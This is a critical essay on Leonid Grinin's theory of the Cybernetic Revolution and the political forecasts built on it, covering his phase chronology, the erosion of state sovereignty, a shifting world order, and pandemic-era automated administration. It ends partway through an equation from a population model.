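# Leonid Grinin on the political and social order of a cybernetic society

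## Grinin's theory of the Cybernetic Revolution and its timetable

Leonid Grinin, born in 1958 in Kamyshin in Russia's Volgograd region, is a philosopher of history and sociologist. He directs the Volgograd Center for Social Research and works at HSE University in Moscow and the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He has written most of his work on technology with Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev. They argue that humanity is more than halfway through its third great technological revolution, comparable to the invention of farming and the rise of machine industry, and that states and societies will have to adapt to it. They base the reasoning and dates of their political forecasts on this theory.

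### Four production principles, three revolutions

In *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, Grinin (2007) divided history by how people produce what they need. He called each major stage a production principle and counted four: hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, industrial and "information-scientific". Each stage after the first begins with a production revolution. A technical change counts as a production revolution only if it reaches the whole economy, opens up a new, widely available resource and raises productivity by orders of magnitude.

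Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) date three revolutions in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*. The Agrarian Revolution began 12,000 to 10,000 years ago and ended 5,500 to 3,000 years ago. The Industrial Revolution ran from the last third of the 15th century to the first third of the 19th. This is far longer than in the usual account, which centres on British cotton and steam, because they count early modern shipping, trade and water-powered machinery as its first phase. The third, the Cybernetic Revolution, started around 1950, and they expect it to end in the 2060s or 2070s.

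The Cybernetic Revolution was called the Information-Scientific Revolution in 2007. In *Macroevolution of Technology*, Grinin and Grinin still wrote of a Scientific-Information Revolution that would turn into a Cybernetic one. Later works use "Cybernetic Revolution" for the whole period, after cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by processing information.

In 2007 Grinin gave two reasons for starting from technology. Changes in production increase surplus and population, which then put pressure on everything else. Other societies can also copy a technology such as the plough, whereas they cannot copy the luck of a neighbour that got rich through conquest or good soil. He did not claim that technology decides everything. He also restricted the scheme to humanity as a whole and warned that applying it to a single country takes special and complicated procedures. This restriction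 is awkward for political forecasting, which eventually has to address particular states.

### The phases and how the dates come out

Each revolution has three phases. In the initial phase, a new sector appears alongside the old economy. In the modernization phase, the inventions spread and improve until their expansion slows. In the final phase, a second burst of invention brings the new way of producing to full strength. Farming began with hoe cultivation, then new crops and animals spread, and finally irrigation and the plough came into use. Industry went from water mills and workshops to steam-driven machines.

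Grinin and Grinin (2015), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, place automation, synthetic materials, space technology and early computing in the initial phase of the current revolution, from the 1950s to the 1990s. They assign the mass spread of computers, the internet and mobile phones to the modernization phase, from the 1990s to about 2030. They expect the final phase, from the 2030s to the 2070s, to be the age of self-regulating systems.

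The future dates rest on one claim: that the phases keep roughly the same proportions in every cycle, while the cycles themselves get shorter. Grinin and colleagues use these lengths ("BP" means years before the present):

| Revolution | Initial phase | Modernization phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrarian | 10,000–7,300 BP (2,700 years) | 7,300–5,000 BP (2,300 years) | 5,000–3,500 BP (1,500 years) |
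| Industrial | 1430–1600 (170 years) | 1600–1730 (130 years) | 1730–1830 (100 years) |
| Cybernetic | 1955–1995 (40 years) | 1995–2030 (35 years) | 2030–2055 (25 years) |

Only the 40 years in the bottom row are fully in the past. To get the next number, take the ratio of the first phase to the second. In the Agrarian Revolution it was 2,700 to 2,300, or 1.17; in the Industrial, 170 to 130, or 1.31. Dividing 40 years by these gives a modernization phase of 34 or 31 years, which would end in 2029 or 2026. The authors settle on 35 years and 2030. The same step again, with the ratios of the second phase to the third, gives a final phase of 23 to 27 years, and they choose 25. (That ends the revolution in 2055, although the text of the same paper has it lasting into the 2060s or 2070s.)

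The calculation rests on only two precedents and supports only a rough forecast, something like "in the second quarter of this century". The result depends heavily on how one dates the phases in prehistory, and the authors have dated them in more than one way. In 2015 Grinin and Grinin gave the Agrarian Revolution phases of 3,000, 3,500 and 2,000 years, which made its middle phase longer than its first. With that ratio, the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution starts in about 2042 instead of 2029.

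The 2022 paper also counts a hunter-gatherer cycle as evidence, but no production revolution in Grinin's sense began it, and in 2007 he tied its phases to glaciers and warming because so little else is known about the period. The argument is also partly circular. Grinin and colleagues point out that the first phase takes up 28 to 33 percent of the cycle in all four production principles, but half of the fourth cycle's 135 years had not happened when they wrote. They had projected those years using the proportions that the figure is supposed to confirm.

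They then fit the curve y = C/(t₀ − t) to the whole series, where y is the rate of technological change in phase changes per year, t is the date, C is a constant and t₀ is the date at which y becomes infinite. A phase of 10,000 years counts as a rate of 0.0001, and a phase of 40 years as 0.025. The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), with t₀ in the early 22nd century. They read t₀ as the point before which acceleration has to give way to something slower, and do not expect infinite progress. But y is calculated from their own list of phases, and any list of turning points that get closer together towards the present will tend to give a curve of this shape. The fit therefore shows that the chronology is regular but can't show that it is right.

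Grinin conceded most of this in 2007, when he wrote that figures and coefficients "cannot prove too much by themselves", especially for ancient periods, and called the lengths of future phases "highly hypothetical", a phrase the 2022 paper repeats.

The published start date of the final phase has shifted somewhat. It was the 2030s to 2040s in 2007, in 2015 and in Grinin and Grinin (2016), *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*. *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, an article from 2014 or later, puts it between the 2020s and the 2030s. The 2022 paper gives 2030 in its tables but expects the present slowdown in technical progress to last until the mid-2030s or the early 2040s. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, declared the modernization phase finished but still expected the final phase to start from the 2030s, which leaves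 several years in neither phase. The pandemic had meanwhile given them a reason to expect acceleration. The dates have not moved steadily earlier or later, and the predicted range is so wide that the forecast would be hard to get wrong.

### Self-regulating systems

Grinin and Grinin defined self-regulating systems in 2015 as systems that respond to feedback from their surroundings and "operate with minimal to zero human intervention". One of their technical examples is an artificial heart that regulates several parameters, selects a suitable mode and detects emergencies. Grinin and colleagues also give a social example, car insurance that charges careful drivers less. The tariff changes how people drive through rewards and punishments, without any official giving an order. They expect social systems like this to multiply late in the century and to steer large numbers of people.

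Self-regulation is a broader idea than artificial intelligence. Antony Harper (2026), in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, a review essay on the three authors' 2024 book *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*, reports that they place AI within the class of self-regulating systems. The class also includes biological and social systems, some of which have little intelligence. Its defining feature is the ability to stay on course without a person, whereas AI is usually defined by a machine's ability to do mental work that people used to do. An agent that works through a long task alone is a much stronger example of self-regulation than a chatbot that waits for a question.

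The concept included politics from early on. The 2015 article lists health monitoring, diet, patients' behaviour and the "prevention of illegal actions" among the things such systems would organize. It also lists control over human behaviour, to remove the errors of the "so-called human factor", as one of the revolution's general characteristics.

### Why medicine, and why ageing

The technologies that should lead the final phase are known by the acronym MANBRIC: medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive. The letters are ordered only for ease of pronunciation, but Grinin and his colleagues regard medicine as the field that integrates the rest.

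Grinin and Grinin argue against computing as the source of the next breakthrough by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. Wool was the most important branch in that revolution's first phase, but cotton, a minor industry in the early 18th century, took over in the last. They infer that the breakthrough comes from a sector that already exists but does not yet lead the economy. Information technology has led since the end of the initial phase of the Cybernetic Revolution, so another sector should now replace it. That sector must also make something people cannot do without, promise high profits for a long time, draw other technologies together and meet little resistance. They rejected green energy because it would coexist with older sources without replacing them, and robotics because in 2015 the investment and the results looked too small. They thought medicine met every condition and that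 a successful way of treating cancer might trigger the breakthrough.

Some of this is persuasive, since people do pay for health when they can, and medicine does absorb robots, sensors, new materials and software. But the claim about low resistance is odd, given how long new drugs spend in trials and approval. The wool-and-cotton rule also excludes computing however much it progresses, because the rule disqualifies whichever field is already in front. The 2015 article put the next qualitative breakthrough in computing, with machines doing most of the programming, in about the 2050s. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and medicine had not overtaken computing.

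As the share of old people rises, the need for treatment grows while the supply of workers shrinks. This gives governments a reason to keep people healthy enough to work longer, which leads to investment in medicine. Better medicine lengthens lives, which ages the population further and increases the need for treatment again. Grinin and colleagues expect this cycle to speed up technology from the 2030s, then slow it down towards the end of the century as older, more conservative populations grow warier of novelty. They are unsure whether such populations will like being steered by automatic systems or rebel against it. In *Sociopolitical Transformations*, Grinin, Grinin and Malkov (2023) describe the resulting society as an elderly one that relies almost entirely on smart technology and AI-based systems.

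### Why the theory leads to political conflict

Grinin argued in 2007 that production can change within a few years, but beliefs and morals change only as generations replace each other. In his view, a society cannot develop faster overall than its slowest part. If technology keeps running ahead, the gap leads to crises and can grow until the system breaks down and another replaces it. He thought the coming gap would be unusually wide. The upheavals between 1830 and 1950, including the world wars, took 120 years, and he expected changes at least as large between the 2040s and the 2090s, within a single lifetime. In the 2016 book, Grinin and Grinin, who call themselves careful optimists, predict that the same lag will cause legal and moral disputes, trade wars and phobias. They would prefer restrictions on a technology to be worked out before it is introduced rather than after it has done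 damage.

The 2015 article gives another reason to expect trouble before the final phase. Late in the modernization phase, existing technologies have spread about as far as they can, and the next breakthrough may require an invention or social conditions that the old institutions do not provide. Grinin and Grinin therefore argue that deep political change has to happen in this phase. As evidence, they cite the 17th and 18th centuries, with revolutions in England, the Netherlands, America and France, and the Thirty Years' War, which ended in the Peace of Westphalia and a new basis for relations between states. They see globalization and a coming "epoch of new coalitions" as the present equivalent.

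The mechanism is plausible, and many historians would accept some version of it, but the timing fits badly. The authors date the end of the Industrial Revolution's modernization phase to 1730, which puts the American and French revolutions well inside the final phase. They give no political parallel for the Agrarian Revolution. In 2007 Grinin had placed the deepest political changes later still, in the second half of a production principle, after the production revolution is over. If upheaval can come before, during or after the breakthrough, the theory would fit the 2020s with or without unrest.

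Harper does not press any of these points. His essay appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, a journal that Grinin co-edits, and most of its 29 pages retell the book chapter by chapter, with admiration. He calls it a "thoughtful, insightful vision" of the next hundred years and accepts the stable proportions between phases as a basis for tentative but reasonable forecasts. He worries instead that self-managed systems stacked on top of one another would form a level of organization "beyond human control", a prospect he finds "both intriguing and frightening". He expects considerable turmoil on the way, and fears that societies that learn little from their mistakes will have slim margins of error and be vulnerable to their own growing complexity and to outside shocks. He would like designers to build variety into the new systems deliberately, because he thinks selection alone would narrow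 them to a dead end.

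## Sovereignty and world order in Grinin's forecasts since 2008

Grinin's theory implies that political institutions fall behind production and then change under pressure. In international relations, he looked for this change in sovereignty, a state's right to decide its own affairs without answering to a higher authority. Grinin (2008) argued in *Globalization and Sovereignty* that globalization was reducing this right and that most governments were deliberately giving up part of it.

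### Why states give up powers

Grinin's argument starts from technology. Trade, finance and communications cross borders easily, and fast-growing fields such as space technology and the internet are supranational by nature. Mobile capital can set off a financial crisis within hours. Governments still work mostly inside their own borders, so in Grinin's view politics has fallen behind an economy that now needs some joint control. He thought governments probably gave up most of their lost sovereignty voluntarily, and complained that other writers described the loss as involuntary.

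Grinin listed setting customs duties, issuing money, borrowing, executing criminals and making election rules among the powers that states no longer exercise alone. He also considered the right to wage war to be under international control, and thought that this no longer hurt national pride. In return for accepting limits, governments expect economic advantages and prestige. They also face peer pressure, because the more countries accept limits, the worse the remaining ones look. He noted that closed countries such as North Korea and Cuba had kept the most sovereignty. Among open, developed countries, the only exception he made was the United States, which sometimes acted regardless of what others thought.

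Grinin (2012), in *New Foundations of International System or Why Do States Lose Their Sovereignty*, distinguished the legal forms that a loss of sovereignty can take. A state can adopt international norms in its own practice, rank international law above national law, accept the decisions of an outside body such as a court, or hand powers to a supranational organization. He considered the last especially important.

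Grinin's most striking example is the euro, for which Europeans gave up currencies they had developed over centuries. A country that adopts it can no longer set its own interest rates or devalue. In return, it gets cheaper trade with its neighbours and a say in a central bank whose decisions would affect it anyway. Membership can do harm, as it did in Greece after 2009, when the country could not devalue to escape a debt crisis. Yet the euro area grew from 15 countries in 2008 to 21 in 2026, so governments evidently still see a benefit.

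Grinin counts a power as reduced once the state stops deciding alone. But a state that signs a treaty it can leave has arguably used its sovereignty, and Britain took powers back by leaving the European Union in 2020. Grinin's 2012 list includes both smoking rules and war and peace, with no way to weigh them against each other. He also has no test for telling a free choice from one that a debtor makes under pressure. His claim that states give up most of their sovereignty voluntarily is plausible, but it is a judgement, because he never measures how much they give up voluntarily.

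### After the mature state

Grinin divides the history of the state into early, developed and mature states. He added the middle type to a two-stage scheme by the anthropologists Henri Claessen and Peter Skalník. The mature state took shape in early modern Europe, partly as states built large modern armies. In 2008 Grinin expected that, after the mature state, larger supranational bodies would eventually replace the state as the principal sovereign, though he thought states would remain the leading players for a long time. In 2012 he compared this process to the difficult rise of centralized states in the Middle Ages, and doubted that it would produce a world government or a United States of Europe.

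Grinin expected countries to differ in their willingness to cede sovereign powers. In 2012 he suggested that China, India, Pakistan and Brazil were less willing, perhaps because their economies were still industrial or partly agrarian and so depended on state protection. Japan, he admitted, was in no hurry either, and its economy does not fit this explanation. He classed Russia as a former superpower that still had ambitions but was "rapidly giving away many sovereign prerogatives", a description that did not last.

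### The epoch of new coalitions

After the financial crisis of 2008, Grinin turned from individual states to the international order. In *Will the Global Crisis Lead to Global Transformations?* (2010), he and Korotayev argued that the United States combined political, military, financial, monetary, economic and technological leadership, and that no country or alliance could take over all of these roles. They therefore expected that no new leader would replace the United States and that its decline would change the structure of the World System, their name for all the world's societies seen as one interdependent system.

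They were especially doubtful about China. Its economy relied on exports and consumed too many resources, and they thought it would need at least 20 to 25 years to become a pioneer of innovation. The United States would therefore remain the most realistic leader for another decade or two, unless Americans undermined their position through a default, an economic collapse or a sharp change in foreign policy.

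They described two ways American dominance could decline. In the gradual one, the United States would join coalitions, make concessions and try to write its remaining advantages into common rules, as first among equals. In the abrupt one, a collapse of the dollar or a default would leave a gap, and governments would hurriedly put together a replacement. They also expected an "epoch of new coalitions", in which states would try out many short-lived and odd partnerships before some became permanent. Their suggestions included enlarging the G7 to take in Brazil, Russia, India and China, or forming a council of 10 to 15 regional unions. They thought slow economic growth over the next 15 to 20 years might even help, by giving politics time to catch up.

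Two years later, in *The Coming Epoch of New Coalitions*, Grinin and Korotayev suggested that the Arab uprisings of late 2010 and 2011 might be the start of this change, which they called a global reconfiguration. In *Global History and Future World Order*, an article from 2015 or later, Grinin, Ilyin and Andreev gave a clearer forecast of the outcome. They expected a world without a leader, made up of large blocs, coalitions and countries that accept common rules and mutual responsibility. They thought the transition would take about two decades and bring more conflict. Their historical survey makes such a change look fairly ordinary, because a stable order that the leading powers accepted usually lasted three to four decades or less.

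Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2021), in *Global trends and forecasts of the 21st century*, called the COVID-19 pandemic a likely turning point for the world order and set out forecasts for the next 10–15, 20–50 and 50–100 years. By 2026 they mentioned it only as one of several shocks. Their list of the main stages in the breakdown of the old order goes from the war in Ukraine in 2014 to the American tariffs of 2018 and then to 2022.

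The expected end of the transition has also changed. The earlier forecast of two decades, starting in 2015 or later, put it in 2035 at the earliest. In *Global Transformations of the World System and Contours of a New World Order*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2024) expect that reconfiguring the world system and forming a new order will take at least two and a half decades, possibly more. That means 2033 at the earliest if the period starts with the 2008 crisis, or about 2049 if it starts at publication. The 2049 date conflicts with the technological timetable, which requires deep political change before the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution begins in the 2030s.

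### Two ways for politics to catch up

The latest version of the forecast is about Donald Trump's second presidency. In *Donald Trump and Radical Reconfiguration of the World-System*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2026) argue that American policy has moved the breakdown of the old order into a new, faster stage. They define reconfiguration as the process in which the political side of globalization catches up with the economic side, which had moved far ahead. The 2008–2009 crisis started this process, and the Arab Spring was its next phase.

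Technology created the integrated economy that politics has to catch up with, and it helps determine which states have power. Grinin and colleagues now define the core of the World System as the regions that have both advanced technology and a stronger military and political system. By this definition, Europe risks dropping out of the core because its technological progress is slowing. The leading countries outside the core are moving towards it, and China now claims to be an alternative centre. The United States has responded with sanctions, high tariffs and bans to protect its technological lead.

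In Grinin's 2008 and 2010 forecasts, politics would catch up with the economy mainly by rising to its level, through supranational unions and joint regulation. The 2026 article also allows the reverse, "the retreat of the economic component toward the level of the political one". Trade barriers and broken supply chains then count as reconfiguration, just as a new treaty organization would. The gap between politics and economics closes either way, so the theory doesn't predict whether there will be more integration or less, which is what a government or a company would most want to know.

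Grinin and his coauthors say that the setbacks prepare the ground for a new order, which cannot form until reconfiguration is complete. They don't explain how the setbacks would lead to that order. Tariffs might push states into regional blocs with common rules, or they might just leave everyone poorer and more suspicious.

### The forecasts against events to 2026

Some of the 2010 forecast has held up well. No country has taken over the whole American role, Chinese growth has slowed, and the United States has made the sharp change in foreign policy that Grinin and Korotayev listed among the ways it could damage itself. But they underestimated Chinese technology. The 20 to 25 years in their forecast would end between 2030 and 2035, yet by 2026 they wrote that China could block key technological processes through its control of rare earth metals.

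The forecast about motives has been the least accurate. In 2010 Grinin and Korotayev predicted that purely selfish national interests would matter much less in foreign policy, and that governments would have to justify large actions by some common good. Their 2026 article describes an American president who humiliates allies, claims foreign territory and has embraced power politics. In 2010 they also wrote that states which crudely pursue their own interests would lose "sooner or later", a prediction that no event could contradict.

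War is even harder to reconcile with the 2008 argument. Grinin claimed that international control covered the right of war and peace, but the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he discussed, had already made this doubtful. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that another large state was willing to ignore such control. The 2026 article calls the invasion a "special military operation", the Russian government's term, and treats it as the start of an accelerated phase. Most of the article is about the damage that American policy has done.

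American controls on AI chips test the technological side of Grinin's argument. In 2008 he wrote that it was impossible to stop or hamper the development of new technologies, and that control over its direction and speed seemed utopian, though he expected regulations and quotas to put some obstacles in its way later. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow its rival. The controls have not stopped AI development in either country, which is consistent with his first claim. But they count against his view that technology makes borders transparent, because a few firms and countries dominate the making of advanced chips, and a government with influence over them can restrict which countries are able to buy the chips.

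In 2010, before most of these events, Grinin and Korotayev predicted a "renaissance" of the state, in which some countries would recover powers that they had given away, sometimes thoughtlessly, to supranational bodies and global capital. Grinin repeated the prediction in 2012. The two regarded such reversals as unavoidable within a long trend, so in their view states could take sovereignty back without ending the trend that Grinin described in 2008. Their examples of earlier reversals were the swing from free trade to protectionism in the late 19th century and the turn from democracy to totalitarianism in the 20th. They thought the return of the state could be long and also useful.

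That was a good call, made years before Britain voted to leave the European Union and before Trump's first tariffs. But it makes the long-term forecast hard to refute, because neither author said how long a reversal could last before it counted as the end of the trend. There is also evidence that the trend continues in some places. Sweden and Finland gave up military non-alignment to join NATO, and Croatia and Bulgaria gave up their currencies for the euro. Fear and trade still lead governments to pool powers with partners they trust, but Grinin's claim was about the world as a whole.

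Grinin's view of Europe has also shifted. In 2008 he treated European integration as the best example of states benefiting from voluntarily giving up some of their powers. In 2026 he and his colleagues write that Europe's loss of sovereignty, and its reluctance to regain it, have made it passive, while the desire for sovereignty is growing in Asia and Africa. This does not flatly contradict the earlier view, because they mean dependence on American direction more than membership of the European Union. Still, giving up powers voluntarily now looks like a weakness, and the older articles do not explain when it would become one.

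Other writers share Grinin's diagnosis but do not make his forecast. The American foreign-policy scholar Charles Kupchan (2026), in *The World in the Interregnum*, also sees one era ending while the shape of the next remains uncertain. Roy and Pasciuti (2026), in *Editor's Introduction*, summarize a paper by Ege Demirel, Muhammed Kürşad Özekin and Ayça Özekin from the same journal issue as the Trump article. By their summary, the paper argues that the American-led order is weakening and no coherent successor is emerging. This agrees with Grinin about the absence of a new leader but does not support his forecast that rule-bound blocs will follow.

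### Anton Grinin's book and Burovsky's review

Anton Grinin, a co-author of most of the recent articles, published his own book in Russian in 2025, *The Struggle for a New World Order*. Burovsky (2026) reviewed it in *World Order and Its Future*, published in the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, which Leonid Grinin co-edits. The book's eight scenarios include continued American leadership, a concert of powers in which the United States is one of several equals, a world government with control over people's consumption, a "digital concentration camp", several kinds of multipolar world and a global war. Anton Grinin thinks the new order will depend heavily on the goals Russia sets, but that Russia cannot lead without an ideology that attracts other countries.

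Burovsky admires the book for the number of factors it takes into account, from migration to drones. He considers a multipolar world inevitable and expects it to be poorer, since each centre of power will pay more to make things at home and spend more on weapons. He hopes that rivalry between equals will also speed up development. Much of the review is about his own theory of a cosmopolitan "super-bourgeoisie", and he tests few of the book's claims against evidence. He bluntly criticizes the more harmonious scenarios for not explaining who would organize a world in which everyone is happy, because he thinks politics is driven by interests rather than appeals to do good. The same objection applies to Leonid Grinin's blocs with their mutual responsibility. Burovsky finds no one, in Russia or elsewhere, with an idea that could unite the world.

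## The pandemic, the electronic state and the cybernetic society, 2020–2024

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments began tracking where residents went and whom they met. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev saw these controls as an early form of a new kind of state, in which automatic systems do much of the work of officials. They made this argument in *COVID-19 Pandemic as a Trigger for the Acceleration of the Cybernetic Revolution*, which first appeared online in 2021, and revised it in *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution?* (2022).

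### From passes to an e-state

A pandemic gives a government an urgent reason to know who is ill and who is breaking quarantine. Officials cannot follow millions of people, so the government turns to electronic passes, QR codes and location tracking. Grinin and colleagues call such tools socio-technical self-regulating systems (SSSs), which check, rate, distribute or punish with few or no officials involved. Once these systems work, governments give them other tasks, such as traffic fines, registration and issuing documents.

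Grinin and colleagues argue that this eventually produces a different kind of state. Under e-government, public bodies remain but use information technology to work more efficiently and offer their services online. In an e-state, many supervisory bodies disappear because SSSs have taken over their work. A tax office that accepts forms online is part of e-government. If software collected the figures from employers and banks, calculated the tax and took the money, and the government then closed the inspectorate, that would be a step towards an e-state.

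The first step is well supported. *Vse (Everyone) Online?*, a study of Russia's digital government portal during the pandemic, also describes wars, famines and pandemics as times when states try out new ways of governing. The later steps are less certain, because a government can drop an emergency tool or keep both the tool and the officials.

The pandemic also matters to Grinin and colleagues because it drew money and attention to medicine, the field they expect to lead the next technological wave. In the revised paper, they also claim that regulators essentially removed the testing of COVID vaccines, which then worked far less well than expected and had very serious side effects. But the main vaccines went through trials with tens of thousands of participants, and serious side effects were rare. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccination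 prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in its first year.

### A fine without an inspector

Grinin and colleagues list fines and passes as examples of SSSs but do not describe a case in detail. Moscow's Social Monitoring app, which the city introduced in April 2020, fits their definition closely. COVID patients who stayed at home had to install it on a phone. The app reported the phone's location and asked for a selfie at unpredictable times, to check that the patient was with the phone. If the patient left home or did not send the photo in time, the system recorded a violation, and the city imposed a fine of 4,000 roubles, then about $55.

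Human Rights Watch reported in May 2020 that the city had issued more than 50,000 of these fines. Some went to people who were asleep when the request came or whose app had stopped working. An inspector at the door would have seen a sick person in bed and left, but the app registered only a missing photo. Its designers had not allowed for innocent reasons.

The app replaced many home visits, but some of the work came back later because people who wanted to contest a fine had to go to an official or a judge. The app therefore saved the state less work than the reduced number of inspectors suggests, and part of the work it saved was shifted to patients, who had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

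### Gains and losses

Grinin and colleagues expect an e-state to be much cheaper to run. It would also give the government faster feedback from citizens, since information would no longer pass through layers of local offices. They think SSSs can also help people directly, and give the example of Chinese software that scanned posts on the social network Weibo for signs of suicide risk and alerted volunteers.

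The same change would make the state stronger and less flexible. Many officials would lose their jobs, and some local governments and inspectorates would disappear or change their role. Administration would depend on the technology and on its programmers, whose mistakes would affect everyone the system covers. Grinin and colleagues argue that citizens would have to adapt to automatic administration much as workers in the early 19th century had to adapt their bodies and habits to machines. Citizens might also feel alienated from a government that seemed impersonal and foreign.

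Grinin and colleagues also expect new social divisions. Systems that rate people could create ranks or even "castes" with unequal rights, for example on medical grounds. People who could not or would not meet the requirements would become outsiders. Older people are the most vulnerable to a disease like COVID, so the state has reason to restrict them most, but Grinin and colleagues think they are also the most attached to their habits and would find the restrictions hardest to bear.

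The authors hope that the two sides will adjust to each other. Protests and frustration would push governments to improve the systems, and people would get used to them, until the process reached an optimum. They expect this to take difficult trial and error and entirely new privacy laws. They don't say whose optimum it would be, and a system that suits most people can still treat a minority badly.

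In the COVID chapter of their 2024 book, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev still expect SSSs to push society towards an e-state, with "positive and strongly negative sides".

### What happened to the controls

Grinin and colleagues wrote that SSSs could spread within 10 to 20 years, or between about 2032 and 2042. It is too early to call this forecast wrong, but their evidence that 2020 and 2021 were a turning point is thin. They cite a modest rise of around 7 percent in the use of facial recognition and a count of messaging apps with location trackers, which are commercial software and have little to do with public administration.

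Governments withdrew most of the controls that the paper describes. Moscow dropped its movement passes in June 2020. China stopped requiring health codes in most public places and shut down its travel-tracking app in December 2022, shortly after large street protests. The European Union let the law behind its COVID certificate expire in June 2023. This counts against a simple version of the forecast, in which emergency systems stay and expand.

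The technology often stayed, however. The World Health Organization took over the EU's certificate technology for a global network of health documents. Moscow's police used face-recognition cameras to catch people breaking quarantine and later to detain protesters.

Russia has also built a system that comes closer to an e-state than any of the pandemic controls. Under a law of April 2023, the authorities can serve a military summons by entering it in an electronic register. The man summoned may then not leave the country, and if he fails to report within 20 days he can lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. By 2025 the authorities were using the register in Moscow and several other regions. The war created the need for this system, so Grinin and colleagues were right that emergencies drive such systems, but they probably put too much weight on disease.

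### China's Social Credit System and the EU ban

Grinin and colleagues see China as the most noticeable case of a government using SSSs to impose patterns of behaviour. They relied on sources from 2016 to 2020, when many observers expected the Social Credit System to give every citizen a score. They noted that much of the system existed only as regional pilots but expected it to spread nationwide.

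China's social credit system is a collection of records, blacklists and rewards, and most of it concerns whether companies obey regulations and pay their debts. There is still no national score for citizens, though some cities tried point schemes for residents. Rongcheng, the best-known of them, later made participation voluntary. In March 2025 the Chinese leadership issued new guidelines, telling officials to keep penalties within the law and make it easier for people to clear their records.

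The part that affects individuals most is the courts' blacklist of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. The *Financial Times* reported 8.54 million people on it in late 2023. Courts decide who goes on the list, and booking systems then block those people from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Only the enforcement is automatic, so this is at most half of an SSS. The blacklist is still severe, but it does not rate people's general behaviour.

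Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned one form of social rating. It prohibits AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as public bodies.

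This rule would probably stop a city from using unpaid parking fines to push a family down the waiting list for a nursery. It would still allow cameras that fine speeding drivers, ordinary credit checks and passes that open doors. The ban addresses the "castes" that Grinin and colleagues feared, but it leaves most SSSs legal. A European country could still become an e-state if its systems kept to separate purposes and met the other rules on automated decisions.

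### Governments and AI decisions since 2025

In recent cases, governments have handed work to AI while keeping people formally in charge. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. A clinician must still review a refusal. The trial applies automatic administration to older people's medical care, much as Grinin and colleagues expected, but it adds a check on treatment rather than replacing an existing inspectorate.

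Albania went further, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would end corruption by taking over decisions on public tenders. In December a court put the director of the agency that had built Diella under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The case supports the warning about programmers, because taking decisions away from officials gives power to the people who build and run the system, and they can be corrupt too.

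The predicted reduction in officials has not happened so far. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, employed about 18 percent of workers in 2023, much the same as before the pandemic.

The hope of mutual adjustment has some support, but the process can be slow and harm people along the way. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to calculate supposed welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. It wrongly demanded money from several hundred thousand people. The government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful and agreed the following year to repay the money. Australia corrected its system because people could sue and journalists could report on it. Grinin and his colleagues expect adjustment to happen gradually, but they say little about the institutions that make it possible.

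### The Cybernetic W-society

The e-state is part of a larger forecast. Grinin, Grinin and Malkov call the elderly, automated society they expect after the revolution Cybernetic W-society. The letter W comes from the work of a team of 13 led by the mathematician Viktor Sadovnichy. Grinin and colleagues explain the letter through two older types of society in a 2023 Russian monograph, *Overcoming the Limits to Growth*.

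An X-society has limited resources, so one person's gain is usually another's loss. Tradition and religion hold competition back, and the authorities distribute many of the resources. A Y-society develops when new technology makes resources grow. Many people can then gain at once, and freedom and competition become useful. In the team's account of history, early states were X-societies, classical Greece was a Y-society, medieval Europe returned to X, and modern capitalism returned to Y. They think growth has been slowing since the 1970s, which would suggest another X-society, but they expect a new type, W, because the world is now interconnected, ageing and dependent on computers.

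Grinin, Grinin and Malkov describe two extremes for this society and expect the real outcome to fall between them. "New feudalism" is a totalitarian system with cybernetic tools. The "World-Organism" runs on cooperation instead of competition. It has highly specialized professions but no discrimination, and people use networks to coordinate their actions and vote directly on decisions. Grinin and his coauthors prefer the World-Organism and think it would need a universal ideology that people of different faiths and nations could share. They also want the future society to protect privacy, individuality and initiative.

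The monograph makes this harder to believe. Before describing the two versions, it lists total control of people's behaviour, through AI and technologies that act on the mind, among the inevitable changes. If that is right, the World-Organism would have the same means of control as new feudalism, and the difference would depend on who used them and whether anyone could stop them. Direct voting does not settle this, because somebody has to write the questions, run the network and protect those who lose the vote.

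The monograph also describes new feudalism in far more conspiratorial terms. In this account, a global elite of financiers, multinational companies and internet giants would rule a population that had a basic income but no property, and would control its thinking, partly through implanted chips. The team presents this as the real meaning of *COVID-19: The Great Reset*, a 2020 book by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and Thierry Malleret. Schwab and Malleret argued that companies should serve more than their shareholders and warned about surveillance, but they did not propose a caste society. The team also suggests, without offering evidence, that this elite would hold down the population by encouraging LGBT communities.

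Other chapters from the same project are milder. In *The Future Society and the Transition to It*, Sadovnichy, Akaev, Ilyin and colleagues (2023) discuss a possible move from market capitalism to equal distribution that still leaves room for private enterprise. They consider the risks of SSSs serious but of unknown scale.

### The mathematical model

The team wanted to improve on *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome that predicted a collapse if growth continued unchanged. They objected that its computer model had no social component. Their own model links nature, ecology, technology, population, the economy, social relations and politics. For the cybernetic society, their main equation for population is:

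dN/dt = rN(1 − x₀/x)(x₀/x)

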